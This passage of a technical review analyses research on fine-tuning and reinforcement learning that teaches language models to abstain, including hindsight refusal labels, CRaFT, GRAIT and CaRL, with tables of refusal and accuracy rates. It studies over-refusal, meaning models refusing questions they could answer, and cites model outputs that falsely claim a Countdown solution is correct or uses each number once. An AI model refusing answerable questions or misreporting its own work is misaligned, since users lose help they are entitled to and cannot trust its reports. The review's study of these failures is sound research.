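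The model they trained with plain hindsight labels refused far less than that, declining only 14.5% of the MMLU test even though 80% of its training responses were refusals. The derivation assumes that training reaches its optimum, and real runs can stop well short of it. How far short depends on the training method. For MMLU, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. For TriviaQA, they trained all the parameters, and the model refused 41% of the test. When a team that included some of the same researchers repeated the TriviaQA experiment with LoRA for *GRAIT*, using the same kind of labels and the same ratio, the model refused only 15%.

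### Which questions can't a model tell apart?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested directly whether similar internal states make refusals harder to learn. They had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted its errors into two kinds. Some wrong answers have little to do with the subject of the question. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace. Other errors come from a real association. A model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly give the city as a place where he studied, but wrongly give it as his birthplace too.

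To separate the two, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, alongside 3,506 correct answers. The model's hidden states, which are its internal numerical representations, largely overlapped between associated errors and correct answers.

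The model was then trained to refuse one kind of error while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. Here the overlap led mainly to under-refusal. With more refusals in the training data, the same overlap should lead to over-refusal, because the model can't change how it responds to one set of questions without changing how it responds to the other.

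The overlap also affects questions about popular subjects. Associated errors made up 14% of responses about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 1% of responses about the least popular. So a model can't avoid these errors by refusing only questions about obscure subjects.

Sometimes a model learns to recognize one reason for refusing but not another. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents as well as memory, includes results for Trust-Align 3B, a small model fine-tuned to abstain. It declined 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7% before fine-tuning, but it also refused 395 (56%) of the answerable questions. The original model had answered 43% of those 395 correctly, compared with 49% of all the answerable questions, so the refused questions were only slightly harder than average. From these figures,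 the fine-tuned model refused about half of the answerable questions that the original model got right.

Models can also refuse answerable questions because of their wording. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) covers questions about a robot's surroundings, where the right response depends on what the robot sees. Models fine-tuned to abstain gave the same reply to the same question in different scenes, and words such as "who" and "design" disproportionately affected whether they declined. Research on harmful requests has found similar causes of excess caution. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes it to learned similarity between harmless and harmful prompts, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) to stock refusal sentences that encourage models to rely on superficial cues.

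One response is to leave ambiguous questions out of the training data. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer would be right. They kept only the quarter of the remaining questions that lay farthest from the classifier's boundary, and assigned each one an answer or a refusal depending on which side it was on.

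Answering and refusing each have a separate F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B scored 80.9 on answering and 73.7 on refusing, compared with 77.3 and 71.6 under R-Tuning. Both scores rose, so the model had not merely started answering or refusing more often. Using the classifier's labels without any filtering gave 78.8 and 72.8, so relabelling explains part of the gain. The method did not always improve both scores. On science questions, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with it scored 2.1 points higher on refusing but 4.7 points lower on answering.

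### Static and dynamic conflict

Zhu and colleagues' explanation of over-refusal also starts with questions that look alike. They call it a static conflict when two questions with similar internal representations carry different labels, one an answer and the other a refusal. To measure it, they take the hidden state of each question from the model's last layer and compare every refused question with every answered one. Their conflict rate is the share of refused questions whose closest answered question has a cosine similarity above a threshold, such as 0.97:

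conflict rate = (refused questions with max cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > threshold) / (all refused questions),

where rᵢ represents a refused question, rⱼ an answered one, and the maximum runs over all the answered questions. Plain hindsight labels produced substantial conflict rates for each combination of model and dataset they examined.

This measure shows that the questions are similar, but not that the model cannot separate them. Two prompts in the same exam format may have a cosine similarity of 0.97 and still differ in ways the model can use.

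Their remedy, CRaFT, selects training examples by certainty as well as correctness. On multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the probabilities given to the four options, so it is highest when the model puts all the probability on one option. On open-ended questions, the model answers each question ten times, and certainty is the average similarity between those answers. CRaFT keeps answers for the known questions with the highest certainty and writes refusals for the unknown questions with the lowest. It drops the cases in between, along with questions the model confidently gets wrong.

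CRaFT argues that certainty changes smoothly as a question's representation changes, while correctness can jump. Its proof attributes the jump to discontinuities in the probability of the right answer, but the softmax function that produces these probabilities is smooth. Only the choice of the most probable answer can jump. That is enough to make labels based on a single attempt unstable, but the argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where CRaFT measures correctness by the probability.

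Dynamic conflict arises because training changes what the model can do. If fine-tuning makes it able to answer a question it used to fail, the refusal in the training data is out of date. To find such questions, CRaFT uses a trial run called rehearsal training. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question.
2. Fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and with high certainty.
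3. Measure the copy's correctness on every question again.
4. Discard questions below the correctness cut-off on which the copy improved.
5. Rank the remaining questions by certainty, select the answers and refusals as described above, and fine-tune the original model on them.

As printed, the algorithm's fourth step keeps a refusal only if correctness fell during rehearsal, so it also discards questions on which nothing changed. On open-ended questions, these include any that the model got wrong ten times out of ten both before and after rehearsal, which are the clearest candidates for refusal. A figure caption in the same paper describes excluding only the questions on which the model improved, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm.

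### How many failures does training repair?

Zhu and colleagues report that rehearsal raised correctness on 69% of the MMLU questions that Llama-3-8B had initially failed, and they take this as evidence of dynamic conflict. The full counts are less impressive:

| Dataset | Rehearsal examples | Questions initially below 0.5 | Of these, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 5,175 | 3,318 (64%) |
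| MMLU | 1,000 | 5,175 | 3,571 (69%) |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 42,457 | 5,034 (12%) |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 42,457 | 9,553 (23%) |

The gap between the datasets comes at least partly from how correctness is measured. On MMLU, correctness is the probability of the right option, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as an improvement. On TriviaQA, it is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so an improvement requires at least one more right answer. Some of these improvements will be luck, because ten new answers from an unchanged model would also differ from the first ten.

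A question counted as improved may still be unknown. A refusal goes out of date only when the question crosses the 0.5 cut-off, and Zhu and colleagues don't count how many did. The rest of their MMLU data also suggests that rehearsal may simply have made the model less confident in general. This would tend to raise the right option's probability where it was low and lower it where it was high, which would produce much the same results. Of the 8,867 questions at or above the cut-off, only 1,169, or 13%, improved.

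Dynamic conflict may still occur, but these counts don't show that it is a major cause of over-refusal. On TriviaQA, most of the failed questions showed no improvement.

### Does CRaFT reduce over-refusal?

The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers before training, after plain hindsight labelling and after CRaFT. The remaining responses are refusals. The researchers trained on MMLU and TriviaQA, and used ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) and Natural Questions (Google queries) as tests outside the training data.

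| Model and test | Original: right / wrong | Plain labels: right / wrong | CRaFT: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
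| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT was designed to reduce over-refusal, but in seven of the eight rows it makes the models refuse more than plain labelling does, giving fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones. In the eighth row it gives more of both.

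Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B lost 10.6 points of right answers and avoided 12.0 points of wrong ones, so about 47% of the net extra refusals replaced a right answer. This is worthwhile if the break-even confidence is above 0.47. On ARC-Challenge, it would need to be above 0.60. For Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, CRaFT lost 0.4 points of right answers and avoided 5.2 points of wrong ones, so the break-even confidence would only need to be above 0.07. Zhu and colleagues rank the methods by their own Truthful Helpfulness Score, on which CRaFT scores higher than plain labelling in all eight rows.

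On MMLU, the CRaFT model got more questions right and fewer wrong than the original Llama-3-8B did when prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. The prompted model got 50.0% right and 17.0% wrong.

When CRaFT's filters were tested separately, the rehearsal filter, which is meant to remove outdated refusals, led to more refusing. On TriviaQA, the certainty filter alone raised Llama-3-8B's right answers from 45.4% to 49.1% and its wrong answers from 13.2% to 18.0%. Adding the rehearsal filter lowered these to 43.5% and 10.9%. One possible reason is that CRaFT aims for a fixed number of refusals, so discarding some changes which questions are labelled with refusals without necessarily reducing the total.

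The choice of answered examples could be another reason. If CRaFT keeps answers only for questions on which the model is very certain, the training data has no examples of answering when the model is only fairly certain. Refusals then make up a larger share of the examples near the boundary, and the model learns to answer only when it is very certain.

### GRAIT and the shared direction of refusals

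In *GRAIT*, Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the training updates themselves. The gradient of an example's loss determines how training on that example changes the parameters. After one small update of size η on example a, the loss on example b falls by approximately

η ⟨∇L(a), ∇L(b)⟩,

where ∇L is the gradient and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. This makes it possible to estimate whether teaching a model to refuse one question also teaches it to refuse another.

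GRAIT uses this estimate twice. First, it compares the gradient of each refusal with the average gradient for refusing unknown questions, and selects the refusals that match it best. Second, it estimates how much training on each selected refusal would make the model refuse unknown questions, and subtracts how much it would make the model refuse known ones. Refusals with a larger difference get more weight in training.

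The examples that best teach a model to refuse unknown questions also tend to be the ones that best teach it to refuse known ones, so it is hard to widen the difference between the two effects. On MMLU, a refusal example's influence on unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with its influence on known ones. The researchers suggest that this may contribute to over-refusal, and conclude that developers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since the correlation comes from one dataset and an approximation that estimates the effect of only one training update.

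GRAIT worked best with the weaker model. With it, Llama-2-7B answered 43.5% of MMLU questions correctly and 27.1% incorrectly, compared with 44.5% and 39.6% under plain labelling. Wrong answers fell by 12.5 points and right answers by one point, which is much better than blanket caution would achieve. Llama-3-8B, however, answered 50.4% correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, so with this model GRAIT, like CRaFT, reduced errors but also lost right answers.

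The weighting is the part of GRAIT meant to limit over-refusal, and its effect was small. Across two models and four tests, it raised the rate of correct answers by 0.3 to 1.7 points over the same method without weights.

Changing the answered examples made a much bigger difference. GRAIT normally keeps the known questions with the highest correctness. The researchers also tried a random selection and the known questions with the lowest correctness, using Llama-3-8B on MMLU:

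| Answered examples | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 |

This fits the explanation for CRaFT's caution. When the training data include answers to borderline questions, the model answers more of them, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues instead describe this as a failure to learn refusal, caused by similar questions carrying opposite labels.

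The paper's theory doesn't explain why the choice of answers changed the refusal rate by a factor of four. It assumes that the average gradients of answers and refusals are close to perpendicular, so training on answers should have almost no direct effect on refusing. The effect must come from something that the averages or the one-update approximation leave out.

The *GRAIT* experiments also include a more favourable result for CRaFT. With LoRA on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B gave 57.8% right and 27.7% wrong answers after CRaFT, compared with 56.6% and 28.3% after plain labelling. CRaFT was slightly better on both measures, which it hadn't been in any of the original comparisons.

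### Changing individual training examples

CRaFT and GRAIT select from refusals the developer has already written. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set affect abstention, and what happens when developers delete, reweight or rewrite them.

They used 64,000 examples from a public instruction dataset and four open-weight models with between one and seven billion parameters. To rank the examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how a slight increase in one example's weight would change a chosen behavior f:

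influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L.

The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, which GRAIT's simpler product leaves out. The behavior was the probability of suitable refusals on 300 separate questions, most of which had either no known answer or a false premise.

Two sets of examples were selected for each model: the 1,600 with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. In one high-scoring example, the prompt was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response was to decline because she is fictional. In a low-scoring example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response was a confident comparison.

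Each model was then retrained from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in those examples with refusals had a strong effect, and replacing them with a promise to comply had the opposite effect. The effect of rewriting generally grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200.

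So an example's influence score is a weak predictor of what will happen if a developer removes the example, but it helps to find places where a new response will matter. This may explain why GRAIT's weights helped so little. However, the two experiments differ because GRAIT reweights deliberate refusals, while Luo and colleagues reweighted ordinary responses.

Rewriting the low-scoring examples also increased unwarranted refusals. When Luo and colleagues did this for OLMo2-7B, recall on unanswerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.63, while the precision of the model's refusals fell from 0.77 to 0.68. They describe the increase in unwarranted refusals as minor, but precision understates it. These scores and the reported accuracy imply that about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable, so we can estimate the share of answerable questions the model refused. The table uses whichever of the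 two selected sets raised recall more.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused: unmodified data | Unanswerable questions refused: rewritten | Answerable questions refused: unmodified data | Answerable questions refused: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 49% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 63% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 63% | 13% | 26% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 63% | 11% | 25% |

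Rewriting 2.5% of the training examples roughly doubled refusals of answerable questions in three of the models and raised them by about two-thirds in the fourth. As in Becker and colleagues' tests, not all of these refusals count as over-refusal.

Refusals placed at random were worse. Rewriting 1,600 random examples as refusals left Qwen3.5-2B's refusal rate on unanswerable questions at 48%, but raised its rate on answerable questions from 13% to about 19%. A generic refusal attached to an ordinary request doesn't help the model learn when to refuse.

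Rewriting the influence-selected examples increased refusals most for questions with no known answer or a false premise, the two types used to select the examples. Refusals increased much less for questions that left out necessary context, and for these, rewriting the selected examples often increased refusals less than rewriting random ones.

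## What happens when hindsight refusals are added to reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every refusal in the training data, including refusals of questions the model can usually answer. Reinforcement learning can also lower a refusal's probability, because it scores each response against the model's other attempts at the same question. Guan and colleagues used this scoring in CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning), which turns a model's failed attempts into refusals during training. CaRL nearly eliminated wrong answers on the kind of puzzle used in training and halved them on another kind. It is less clear how much over-refusal it caused.

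### How models fail at puzzles beyond their ability

Without encouragement to admit ignorance, the open-weight models that Guan and colleagues tested on Countdown almost never refused, even though Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. When encouraged, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused some puzzles, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still refused none.

Qwen3-32B had 20% under-refusals and 3.4% over-refusals, apparently in prompted runs. Guan and colleagues describe this as a sixfold bias towards over-confidence, but the ratio depends on the mix of puzzles, because a model can under-refuse only on puzzles it can't solve.

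Between 57% and 68% of the wrong responses, depending on difficulty, contained what the researchers call specious reasoning, a plausible derivation with a hidden error. In one case the model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6. Its expression equaled 17 but used the 6 twice, and the model then checked its work and wrote that it had used each number once. In another 30% to 40% of failures, the model kept proposing new combinations without recognizing that it was making no progress. In the rest, it repeated the same steps in a loop. These loops fell from 13% to 2% of failures as the puzzles got harder.

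Wrong attempts were also expensive. Under-refusals took two to three times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as proper refusals.

### How CaRL adds refusals

CaRL rewards a right answer with +1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, so the break-even confidence is 0.5. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each puzzle in the batch.
2. A program checks the answers and assigns the rewards. It recognizes refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't solve the problem."
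3. For each wrong attempt, the program makes a copy that ends in a hindsight refusal instead of an answer.
4. The copy joins the batch with a reward of 0. The original wrong attempt stays in, with its reward of −1.
5. GRPO calculates the advantages from the enlarged batch and updates the model.

Guan and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 hindsight refusal augmentation. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B for three passes over 3,000 Countdown puzzles, 1,000 each with four, six and eight numbers. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of puzzle generators and automatic checkers.

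### When does the reward favour refusing?

CaRL writes a refusal for every wrong attempt, even on puzzles the model usually solves. With supervised fine-tuning, this would be the same as the one-attempt labelling rule. A short derivation, original to this report, shows that GRPO treats these refusals differently.

Suppose the model makes G attempts at a question, gets k of them right and never refuses on its own. Each of the G − k wrong attempts adds one refusal, so the group contains G + (G − k) = 2G − k responses. The right answers add k to the total reward, the wrong answers subtract G − k, and the refusals add nothing. The mean reward is therefore

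(2k − G) / (2G − k).

A refusal earns 0, so it has a positive advantage only when this mean is negative, which happens when k is less than G/2. Training thus makes refusals more likely on questions where fewer than half of the attempts succeed, and less likely where more than half do. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the size of the advantage:

refusal's advantage = (G − 2k) / √((G − k)(G + 4k)).

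CaRL uses G = 16, so if the model gets 4 attempts right, the 12 wrong ones add 12 refusals. The mean reward of the 28 responses is then −8/28, or −0.29, and a refusal has an advantage of +0.41. If the model gets 12 right, the 4 wrong attempts add 4 refusals. The mean reward of the 20 responses is then 8/20, or +0.40, and a refusal has an advantage of −0.50.

| Right attempts out of 16 | Added refusals | Mean reward | Advantage: right answer | Advantage: wrong answer | Advantage: refusal |
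|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −0.50 | none given | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 12 | −0.29 | +1.84 | −1.02 | +0.41 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.00 | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 4 | +0.40 | +0.75 | −1.75 | −0.50 |

If the model also refuses some attempts on its own, those refusals make the group larger but don't change the total reward. Training then favours refusing when the model gives more wrong answers than right ones.

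With the added refusals, the threshold stays at the break-even confidence of the three-way reward, but the group always contains a refusal to reinforce. This matters most when all 16 attempts fail. Without added refusals, they would all earn −1, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem in robotics by rewriting the instruction to match what the robot did.

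The derivation assumes that each added refusal joins the group of the question it came from and counts as much as a sampled attempt. The published algorithm is consistent with this assumption because it adds the refusals before computing the group advantages, but it doesn't specify the details. If the mean came only from the sampled attempts, it would be (2k − G)/G, which has the same sign, so the threshold would still be half.

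The paper also doesn't explain how the update handles text the model didn't generate. GRPO normally limits how much one update can change a response's probability by comparing the new probability with the one the model assigned when it sampled the response. A program inserted the refusal sentence, so this comparison may not work as usual. That could change how much training raises or lowers a refusal's probability, but not the direction of the change.

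### How this differs from imitation

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 12 of 16 attempts. If a developer relabels the four failures as refusals and trains the model to imitate all 16 responses, the fully trained model will refuse the question 25% of the time when sampling. Under CaRL, the same four refusals have a negative advantage, so further training keeps lowering the refusal rate.

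An update can still go in the wrong direction by chance. A question with a true pass rate of 0.6 yields fewer than eight right answers out of 16 about 14% of the time, and in those rounds training favours refusing it. Unlike an error in a fixed label, this mistake lasts only one round, because the model makes new attempts on the next pass through the data. The new attempts also reflect any improvement in the model's ability, so refusals don't become outdated, a problem CRaFT tried to solve with rehearsal training.

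CaRL doesn't solve the problem of questions that look alike to the model. Suppose the model gets one question right 4 times out of 16 and a similar one right 12 times. The harder question adds 12 refusals with an advantage of +0.41 each, or +4.9 in total, and the easier one adds 4 refusals with −0.50 each, or −2.0 in total. If the model can't tell the questions apart, the combined effect favours refusing both, even though the model's pass rate across the pair is half.

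The derivation also treats every refusal of a question alike, but a reasoning model decides whether to refuse after working on the puzzle. By then, it may have much better evidence about whether its answer is correct than the pass rate provides. In Countdown, it can evaluate its expression and check whether the result equals the target. If the result is wrong, refusing is better than presenting the expression as correct, even if the model usually solves that puzzle.

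Guan and colleagues added the refusals to teach this choice, since each one follows the same reasoning as a wrong answer but earns a higher reward. Under GRPO, the training signal for it is clearest when every attempt fails. Each wrong attempt then has an advantage of −1 and its copy ending in a refusal has +1, so the effects on their shared reasoning roughly cancel and training mainly changes the ending. When 12 of 16 attempts succeed, both endings have negative advantages, −1.75 for the wrong answer and −0.50 for the refusal. Training then discourages the wrong answer more strongly, but it also discourages the refusal, even though refusing would have been the better way to end that attempt.

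### Results on Countdown and Sudoku

Guan and colleagues tested the models on 300 new Countdown puzzles and 100 Sudoku puzzles, with eight responses to each. The training did not include Sudoku. The comparison includes ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and a supervised baseline trained to imitate a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals. The table gives percentages of all responses.

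| Model and training | Countdown: right | Countdown: wrong | Countdown: refused | Sudoku: right | Sudoku: wrong | Sudoku: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 59.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL | 64.1 | 35.6 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 59.1 | 6.9 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, CaRL | 61.0 | 2.7 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 23.1 | 30.6 |
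| Qwen3-14B, original | 63.3 | 28.9 | 7.9 | 50.8 | 39.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary RL | 56.4 | 41.4 | 2.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, supervised | 63.1 | 5.5 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, CaRL | 67.3 | 0.3 | 32.5 | 44.9 | 19.6 | 35.5 |

Some of these refusal rates differ from those in the paper. Guan and colleagues define a reliability score as the share of right answers plus half the share of refusals, so the refusal rate is twice the difference between reliability and accuracy. For CaRL with Qwen3-8B on Sudoku, that gives 30.6%, but the paper reports 36.6%. The table uses the calculated rates throughout because they are also consistent with the paper's "futile rate", the share of unsolved attempts that end in a wrong answer instead of a refusal.

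On Countdown, CaRL reduced the futile rate as intended, from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B, and both models gave slightly more right answers than before. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead made refusals less common. It penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. After this training, Qwen3-8B refused only 0.3% of the time.

The original models refused 13.9% and 7.9% of the time here, although the paper's text gives 0% for untrained models. Guan and colleagues justify the added refusals by arguing that models hardly ever refuse on their own, but at a rate of 13.9%, a group of 16 attempts would contain about two refusals on average if the training prompt was the same. The rarity of refusals may therefore be only part of why adding them helped, although Qwen3-8B refused just 0.5% of Countdown puzzles after training with the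 same three-way reward but no added refusals.

On Sudoku, Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed, going from 46.88% to 46.25% (375 to 370 right responses out of 800), while its wrong answers fell by half. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 50.75% to 44.87%, a loss of 47 right responses. That drop is probably too large to come from chance variation between repeated attempts at the same 100 puzzles, but a single training run can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

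The added refusals may not have caused this loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown reduced Qwen3-14B's Sudoku accuracy even more, to 43.63%, without making the model refuse more often. Training on one kind of puzzle may have made the model worse at the other. At both model sizes, training with CaRL led to more right answers and fewer wrong ones on Sudoku than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

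After CaRL training, Qwen3-14B gave 5.9 points fewer right answers and 20.0 points fewer wrong ones than the original model. This trade is worthwhile if wrong answers are harmful enough to put the break-even confidence above 5.9 / 25.9, or about 0.23. CaRL trained the model for a break-even confidence of 0.5, so by its own standard this was an improvement.

### Why did the supervised baseline collapse?

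The supervised models did nearly as well as CaRL on Countdown, but on Sudoku neither model produced a right answer in 800 responses, and they refused 95% and 90% of the time. Guan and colleagues conclude that the supervised models had memorized a pattern while the CaRL models had learned the limits of their abilities.

Excessive refusal can explain only part of the result. The supervised Qwen3-14B answered 9.5% of the time (76 responses), and all of its answers were wrong. The original model was right 56% of the time when it answered. Training probably damaged the fine-tuned model's ability to solve Sudoku or to write out a solution in the required form, though the model may instead have attempted only the hardest puzzles.

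The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is one possible cause. It was 80 times higher for the supervised baseline (8 × 10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (1 × 10⁻⁶). *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) uses a supervised rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to train a small model to output "NA" for problems that it fails on all of several attempts. The two set-ups differ in other ways, and a rate that suits one may not suit the other. But a fair test of imitation against reinforcement learning would try several rates for each, and Guan and colleagues report only one for each.

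Imitating refusals doesn't always lead to mass refusal. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and added refusals written by a larger model to the training data. Tripling the share of refusals in that data barely changed how often the model refused test questions, which was 10.9% of the time with a 10% share, 13.1% with 20% and 10.7% with 30%. Correct answers fell from 53.0% without refusals in the training data to 50.5% with the largest share. All three test sets required the same kind of search, so the experiment didn't include a change of task like the one from Countdown to Sudoku.

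Guan and colleagues also argue that supervised training fails to extrapolate to harder puzzles. For Qwen3-8B, the supervised model's futile rate rose from 2.8% on puzzles with four numbers to 20.4% on puzzles with eight, while CaRL's rose from 2.0% to 8.1%. This comparison favours CaRL on hard puzzles, but it doesn't test extrapolation, because the training data included equal numbers of puzzles at each of these levels.

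### Did CaRL preserve the models' abilities?

Guan and colleagues claim that CaRL reduces futile reasoning "without sacrificing utility". To support this, they also tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The refusal rates below again come from the reliability scores.

| Test | Original: right | Original: wrong | Original: refused | CaRL: right | CaRL: wrong | CaRL: refused |
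|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.4 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 74.6 | 17.5 | 7.9 |
| GPQA | 59.9 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 23.0 | 18.7 |

The model's right answers fell by 0.8 points on AIME and 1.5 on GPQA, while its wrong answers fell by 7.1 and 17.2 points. These are good results for a model that had practised refusing only on arithmetic puzzles, but it still answered incorrectly much more often on both than on Countdown. It refused 93% of the attempts it didn't solve on Countdown, 57% on Sudoku, 45% on GPQA and 31% on AIME.

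However, a change in accuracy is the net result of the right answers a model gains by getting better at solving questions and those it loses by refusing questions it could have solved. Qwen3-8B's 1.3-point gain on Countdown under CaRL could reflect a small improvement in skill with no over-refusal, or a 5-point improvement offset by 3.7 points of over-refusal.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of what practice alone could achieve. It raised Qwen3-8B's Countdown accuracy to 64.08%, compared with 61.00% for CaRL. If the CaRL model had learned to solve as many puzzles, it lost about 3.1 points by refusing, or nearly 5% of the right answers it could have given. That would be a small loss compared with the 32.9 points of wrong answers it avoided. But the two models may not have learned equally well. Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-14B worse at the task it was trained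 on, and CaRL outscored it by 10.8 points, so it isn't a reliable baseline for that model.

On GPQA, gains and losses may have offset each other. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. If the original model had only been guessing on the questions that CaRL refused, those refusals would have lowered accuracy by about 4.7 points, but accuracy fell by only 1.5. Either CaRL did better than the original model on the questions it answered, or the original model did worse than random guessing on the ones CaRL refused. Random variation may also explain some of the gap.

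Guan and colleagues could have settled the matter directly by measuring over-refusal in the CaRL models, as they had in Qwen3-32B. Their results don't include this over-conservative share for the CaRL models. Calculating it would require the trained models' pass rates when they must answer.

The reliability score can't replace this measurement. It gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, which is CaRL's reward of +1, 0 and −1 rescaled. A higher score therefore shows that training increased the reward it was meant to increase, but it doesn't show which puzzles the model refused.

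The researchers also found that the larger parameter changes in Qwen3-8B were mainly in layers 31 to 35, near the model's output. They suggest that CaRL altered decisions about whether to answer without disrupting the underlying reasoning. The location of the changes fits that explanation, but a change near the output can still suppress answers the model would have got right.

One of the paper's examples shows why the over-conservative share matters. After CaRL training, the model tried the puzzle with target 151 and printed an expression equal to 89 under a heading that called it final and correct. It then added that the result wasn't 151 and refused, saying it had found no valid expression. Guan and colleagues present this as the model recognizing its limits. The model was honest about its search, which is better than the original model's false claim of success, but the puzzle does have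 a solution. This was an over-refusal if the trained model could find that solution in most attempts, but the paper gives no pass rate for the puzzle.

CaRL also shortened responses, though less than its aim of aborting futile reasoning might suggest. On eight-number puzzles, Qwen3-8B used an average of 6,156 tokens after CaRL, 33% fewer than after supervised training (9,133) and 13% fewer than after reinforcement learning with a three-way reward but no added refusals. A hindsight refusal keeps all of the failed reasoning and changes only the ending, so it is an example of admitting failure after a full attempt, not of stopping early.

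Countdown and Sudoku suit this kind of training unusually well because a model can check its own answers. It can work out a Countdown expression or compare a completed Sudoku grid with the rules, but it has no similar way to check a birthday it only partly recalls. Guan and colleagues chose puzzles to separate limits of reasoning from gaps in knowledge, and they leave factual questions for future work.

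The puzzles also have known solutions, so CaRL's results don't show whether a model trained this way would recognize an unanswerable question, such as a Countdown target that no combination of the numbers can reach or a Sudoku grid whose given digits already break the rules.

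## Can a reward for abstaining set the boundary without written refusals?

Instead of writing refusals, a developer can let the model decline in its own words and give each refusal a reward between those for right and wrong answers. In theory, the model then learns to refuse when its confidence is below the level at which answering and refusing have the same expected reward. But a fixed reward often produces a model that never refuses or one that refuses everything. Several groups have found ways to avoid both extremes, though their models usually give fewer right answers as a result.

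### When none of the attempts is a refusal

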